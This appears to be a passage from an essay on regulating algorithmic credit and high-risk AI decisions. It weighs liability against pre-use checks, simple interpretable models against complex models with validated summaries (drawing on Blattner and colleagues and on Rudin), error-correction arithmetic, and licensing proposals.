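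Lawsuits work best when victims can see for themselves how they were harmed. A pedestrian knows that a car hit her, but a refused applicant may not know that the refusal was a mistake. A duty to give reasons can help the applicant find out, but only if the reasons given accurately reflect how the system reached its decision.

Companies usually know more than regulators about the risks they create, which favours liability. In Shavell's model, a regulator that cannot tell companies apart has to set one standard for all, which is too strict for the safer ones and too lax for the riskier ones. But a lender with a black-box model may not know whether its own denial letters are accurate, and a company that underestimates a risk takes even less care. A test before use would produce information that neither the company nor the regulator has.

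Schwartzstein and Shleifer (2013), in *An Activity-Generating Theory of Regulation*, argue that such information can be worth paying for even from the companies' point of view. Courts make errors, and this unpredictability discourages useful activity. More companies might go ahead if they could meet a safety standard in advance and then face smaller penalties or none. This could suit the lenders that avoid machine learning because they are unsure whether their explanations would satisfy the law.

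Whether a company can pay for the harm it causes is less of a concern with loans, since a bank can usually compensate one applicant. A small supplier of scoring software might not be able to compensate thousands of applicants, and no developer could pay for an irreversible disaster caused by an advanced AI model. The case for intervening before use is strongest for advanced models, although nobody yet knows what their developers should have to prove.

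Cost is one reason to wait until harm occurs, because a regulator has to check every system, including the harmless ones, while courts deal only with harm that has happened. But courts are expensive too. Shavell cites estimates that the liability system spends a dollar or more on administration for every dollar a victim receives. Another reason to wait is that some harms appear only once a system is in use. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* (2026) therefore argues that checks beforehand cannot anticipate every harm and that remedies afterwards deserve more attention.

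Shavell concluded that using both regulation and lawsuits is often best. The regulator sets a minimum standard, lower than it would need to be without lawsuits, and the threat of lawsuits pushes the riskier companies to do more. If lawsuits are rare enough, they add nothing, and preventing harm depends entirely on the standard. Credit refusals look close to that case. But the argument only supports checking something before use, not checking explanations in particular or requiring a simple model.

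### What a regulator gives up by insisting on simple models

Blattner and colleagues studied that choice with a model of a regulator and a lender who want slightly different credit scores. The lender wants the most accurate predictions. The regulator may also want a smaller gap between racial groups, or scores that stay reliable in a recession. The regulator cannot understand a whole boosted-tree model, so it can either restrict the lender to a formula short enough to read and control completely, or let the lender build any model and check a simple summary of it. The summary is the formula on a few variables that most closely reproduces the model's scores. The regulator dictates the weights in that summary and leaves everything else about the model to the lender.

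One of their examples uses past defaults and home-equity credit lines. Having a credit line might be a good sign in normal times and a bad one in a recession. Suppose half of all applicants have a credit line, and that having one is unrelated to past defaults. The lender's model rates people with a credit line 8 points lower on risk than people without one. The regulator, worried about a recession, wants them rated 4 points higher. The lender and the regulator agree about past defaults and about the average risk.

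| What the regulator does | How far each score is from the one it wants |
|---|---|
| Allows only past defaults in the model | 2 points |
| Allows both, but checks only the weight on past defaults | 6 points |
| Allows both, but checks only the weight on credit lines | 0 points |

A summary can therefore do better or worse than a ban on complex models, depending on whether it covers the point in dispute. Blattner and colleagues proved a general version. If *f* is the lender's preferred score and *f*ᴾ the regulator's, the regulator does better with a complex model and a summary whenever

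min E[(*f* − *f*ᴾ − summary)²] < min E[(*f*ᴾ − simple model)²]

The left side is the part of their disagreement that the best-fitting summary does not capture. The right side is the part of the regulator's ideal score that the best simple model does not capture. Simple models are better if the disagreement is large and hard to summarise, or if a simple model can come very close to what the regulator wants.

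They then tested the options on about 300,000 credit-bureau files of people who had opened a credit card in 2012, keeping a fifth of the files for evaluation. The complex model used 518 variables and the simple one used five. The lender approved anyone with at least an 85% predicted chance of repaying.

| Rule | Approval gap between minority and other applicants | Average squared prediction error |
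|---|---|---|
| No constraint | 4.5 points | 0.0934 |
| Simple model, lender sets the weights | 1.8 points | 0.1103 |
| Simple model, regulator sets the weights | 1.0 point | 0.1142 |
| Complex model, general-purpose summary | 0.9 points | 0.1025 |
| Complex model, summary aimed at group differences | Almost 0 | 0.1031 |

In their introduction, Blattner and colleagues write that a simple model reduced the gap by only 1.0 points, but their results show the gap falling to 1.8 or 1.0, so the simple models narrowed it a good deal. The complex model with a targeted summary narrowed it further and predicted more accurately.

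The recession test was more artificial because it assumed that 50,000 recently rejected people would all repay in good times and all default in bad ones. In the recession, complex models with either summary again predicted better than simple ones. But the lender gave good times 80% of the weight, and on that measure the complex model with a targeted summary did worse than a five-variable model that the lender fitted to suit its own goals, with an error of 0.131 against 0.123.

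Although the summaries are called "ex-post explanations", the regulator checks them before the lender uses the model, and applicants never see them. The results therefore do not support using a system first and explaining its decisions later. Blattner and colleagues consider penalties for bad outcomes as a supplement, but point out that a regulator who looks only at outcomes cannot easily tell a bad model from bad luck.

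The comparison also assumes that the lender does not want to deceive anyone and that the regulator cares only about averages. Such a regulator would miss one applicant's out-of-date file.

The simple model was also a weak comparison, because most of its loss in accuracy came from dropping variables rather than from using a simpler kind of formula. When Blattner and colleagues gave all 518 variables to a logistic regression, which adds up a weighted score, its error was 0.0955, close to the boosted trees' 0.0934. Nobody could follow 518 weights at once, but a model with 20 or 30 might recover much of the accuracy and still be readable.

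### Whether interpretable models are less accurate

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) calls it a myth that a model must give up interpretability to be accurate. Her claim is mainly about structured data with meaningful variables, such as income or the number of late payments, where she finds that simple and complex methods often perform about equally well.

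Rudin's best-known example is COMPAS, a commercial system that US courts use to predict whether someone will be arrested again. It uses more than 130 factors. Rudin compares it with three rules that a search program found in data from Broward County, Florida. The rules predict an arrest within two years if someone is a man aged 18 to 20, is aged 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, or has more than three prior offences. The rules and COMPAS had similar error rates. A defendant can see that the rules use age and sex, and might well object to them for that reason.

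Fewer inputs also mean fewer mistakes to find. If staff enter each item wrongly 1% of the time, about 73% of forms with 130 items will contain an error (1 − 0.99¹³⁰), compared with about 5% of forms with five items.

In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a contest in which it asked entrants to build a black-box model that predicted default and then explain it. Rudin's team entered an interpretable model instead and won a prize, and she reports no difference in performance between the two kinds.

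Rudin also gives a reason to expect such results elsewhere. She conjectures that if a dataset allows many different models of almost equal accuracy, at least one of them is probably simple. Finding that model can still be hard. The program that produced the three rules minimises the share of wrong predictions plus a penalty for each rule. With a penalty of 0.01, it adds a rule only if that prevents at least one more error in every 100 cases. Searching all the possible lists takes clever algorithms, and many organisations lack the experts needed to decide what counts as interpretable in a given field.

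Recent comparisons mostly support Rudin on structured data. An explainable boosting machine is an interpretable model that fits a curve for each input and adds up the curves' heights, sometimes with extra terms for pairs of inputs. *Target leakage, not model class, explains reported accuracy in survey-based cardiovascular screening* (2026) reports that this model had an accuracy score of 0.8430 on heart-disease screening, against 0.8439 for CatBoost, a boosted-tree program, and 0.8440 for TabICL, a large pretrained model for tables. The explainable boosting machine scored 88,413 people in a tenth of a second, while TabICL took about 19 minutes. For lending, *Enhancing ML Models Interpretability for Credit Scoring* (2025) describes the same type of model as comparable in accuracy to XGBoost, the boosted-tree program that Blattner and colleagues used.

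In the data that Blattner and colleagues used, where both methods had every variable, boosted trees picked out the riskier of two borrowers 86.7% of the time and logistic regression 86.3%. The FinRegLab study seems to conflict with this result because its boosted trees clearly beat its logistic regression, but that regression had far fewer features.

Matching a black box's accuracy is less impressive if nobody can read the interpretable model. Koike (2026), in *BAM*, argues that the curves and contour plots in leading interpretable models are often too irregular for practitioners to check against what they know. He proposes restricting each curve or plot to a simple bell-like shape. On six datasets, this came close to the accuracy of the more intricate models. Compact models also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) tested 16 interpretable methods on 216 datasets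 and found that those designed to keep models small took significantly longer.

The case is weaker for images. Rudin describes networks that classify a bird by comparing parts of the picture with parts of training pictures, about as accurately as the black boxes they are based on. A user can see which patches the network matched, but the network still learned its own measure of similarity.

Rudin suggests two rules. One would forbid a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. In principle this sacrifices no accuracy, but somebody has to look for the interpretable model, and a company that sells black boxes has little reason to look hard. The other, weaker rule would make companies report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. Companies would at least have to try those methods, and others could criticize a poor attempt.

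### How many errors people would have to correct

A less accurate model can still result in fewer uncorrected errors if people catch more of its mistakes. Suppose that in 1,000 decisions, a complex model gets 100 wrong and a simple one gets 120 wrong. If the people affected get 5% of the complex model's errors corrected, 95 remain. The simple model does better only if they get more than 25 of its 120 errors corrected, or about 21%.

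In general, if the error rates are *e* and the shares corrected are *c*, the simple model leaves fewer errors when

*c*(simple) > 1 − [*e*(complex) / *e*(simple)] × [1 − *c*(complex)]

This assumes that people can get any error corrected. In lending, they challenge wrong refusals but have no reason to challenge a loan they should not have received. If half of each model's errors are wrong refusals and people correct 5% of the complex model's, the simple model needs a much higher success rate.

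| Errors by the simple model per 1,000 decisions (complex model: 100) | Share to correct if people challenge any error | Share of wrong refusals to correct if people challenge only those |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5% | 5% |
| 105 | 9.5% | 14% |
| 110 | 14% | 23% |
| 120 | 21% | 37.5% |

There are no good public figures to compare with these, but 37.5% looks unattainable, since only about one in 20 consumers moved into a better risk category even with the Federal Trade Commission's expert help. Some errors can't be corrected by anyone, because the applicant's data is right and she would have repaid despite the odds against it. Appeals alone are therefore unlikely to justify insisting on a simple model that makes 20% more errors than the complex one. If both make the same number of errors, any improvement in correction is a gain.

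A developer who can read a model may also correct errors without waiting for appeals, by finding a faulty rule and fixing it for everyone, as with the pneumonia model that treated asthma as protective. If one such rule caused 30 of the simple model's 120 errors, removing it could cut the total to 90. For medical uses, the calculation should also weight each error by the harm it does, because a hospital would accept many extra false alarms to avoid one missed cancer.

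### Making companies justify their systems first

Malgieri and Pasquale (2023), in *Licensing high-risk artificial intelligence*, propose that a high-risk system should be illegal until its provider obtains a licence. The provider would have to show that the system is secure, non-discriminatory, accurate, appropriate and correctable. A public authority would evaluate this justification, and the public could read at least a summary. An earlier version, *From Transparency to Justification* (2022), describes this as a presumption that high-risk models are unlawful. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, lets most providers of Annex III systems assess their own compliance.

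Malgieri and Pasquale argue that lawsuits take years and that companies treat small fines as a cost of doing business. Acting late can also leave a regulator with no good option. When Italy's data protection authority blocked the companion chatbot Replika in 2023, some users who had come to depend on it were distressed. Malgieri and Pasquale think the ban was right and that an earlier check would have avoided the dilemma. They would keep lawsuits and audits alongside licences, a combination similar to the one Shavell's model supports.

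To limit the burden, they would start with the largest companies, perhaps those whose systems affect more than a million people. Licence fees could help pay for the regulator, which would still need enough experts to challenge what companies tell it. Without those experts, licensing could become a formality. The FDA already clears most AI medical devices by comparing them with an earlier product.

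Explainability is not among the five conditions. A company could use test results to show that a black box was accurate and did not discriminate, but correctability would be harder to show for a model with 500 inputs. A regulator could test correctability by planting errors in a sample of files, sending out the usual letters and counting how many errors people find. This would measure how well explanations work for any kind of model.

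Muralidharan and Savulescu (2026), in *All you need is…. justification*, want a different kind of justification, one that helps people understand why a decision is correct. They argue that this does more for fairness, and for people's ability to contest decisions, than revealing how the algorithm works. It would help an applicant judge whether the lender's criteria make sense. But like the justifications Górski wants from lenders, it could be sound and still not describe how the model reached the decision.

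### Four designs compared

| Design | Accuracy | Correcting errors | Resistance to manipulation | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable models only | Often little loss on structured data, probably more on images and text | Easiest, if people can see the model and their own data | Strong if the model is public, though the company still chooses its inputs | Skilled staff, and lost benefits where complex models are better |
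| Complex models with an explanation method validated before use | Close to the best available | Good if the test covers individual explanations as well as averages | Moderate, because companies can tune a model to a known test | New tests whenever the model changes |
| Proof of performance before use, with reasons afterwards | Best available, with evidence to support it | Uncertain, because nobody has to check the reasons | Strong for performance if outsiders run the tests, weak for the reasons | Trials or independent test data |
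| Reasons on request only | Unknown to outsiders | Weak, because people must first suspect a mistake | Weak | Cheapest for companies, while affected people bear the cost of errors |

Giving reasons on request is enough for low-stakes decisions that are easy to reverse, such as a film recommendation. Proof of performance suits a device like the one for diabetic eye disease, because a trial can measure its accuracy and a specialist can check its results. It suits lending less well, because refused applicants never get the chance to show that they would have repaid.

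For lending, the choice is between the first two designs, and it depends on an accuracy gap that lenders can measure. A regulator could make interpretable models the default and let a lender use a complex one if it was sufficiently more accurate than the best interpretable alternative and the lender validated its explanations. Independent modellers could build that alternative from the lender's data, so that the lender could not justify a complex model by comparing it with a poor interpretable one. Five fewer errors in every 1,000 decisions might not be enough, because applicants could make up the difference by getting about one in seven of the simple model's wrong refusals corrected. A lender could argue that fewer would be corrected, but it would have to start counting how many refusals it reverses.
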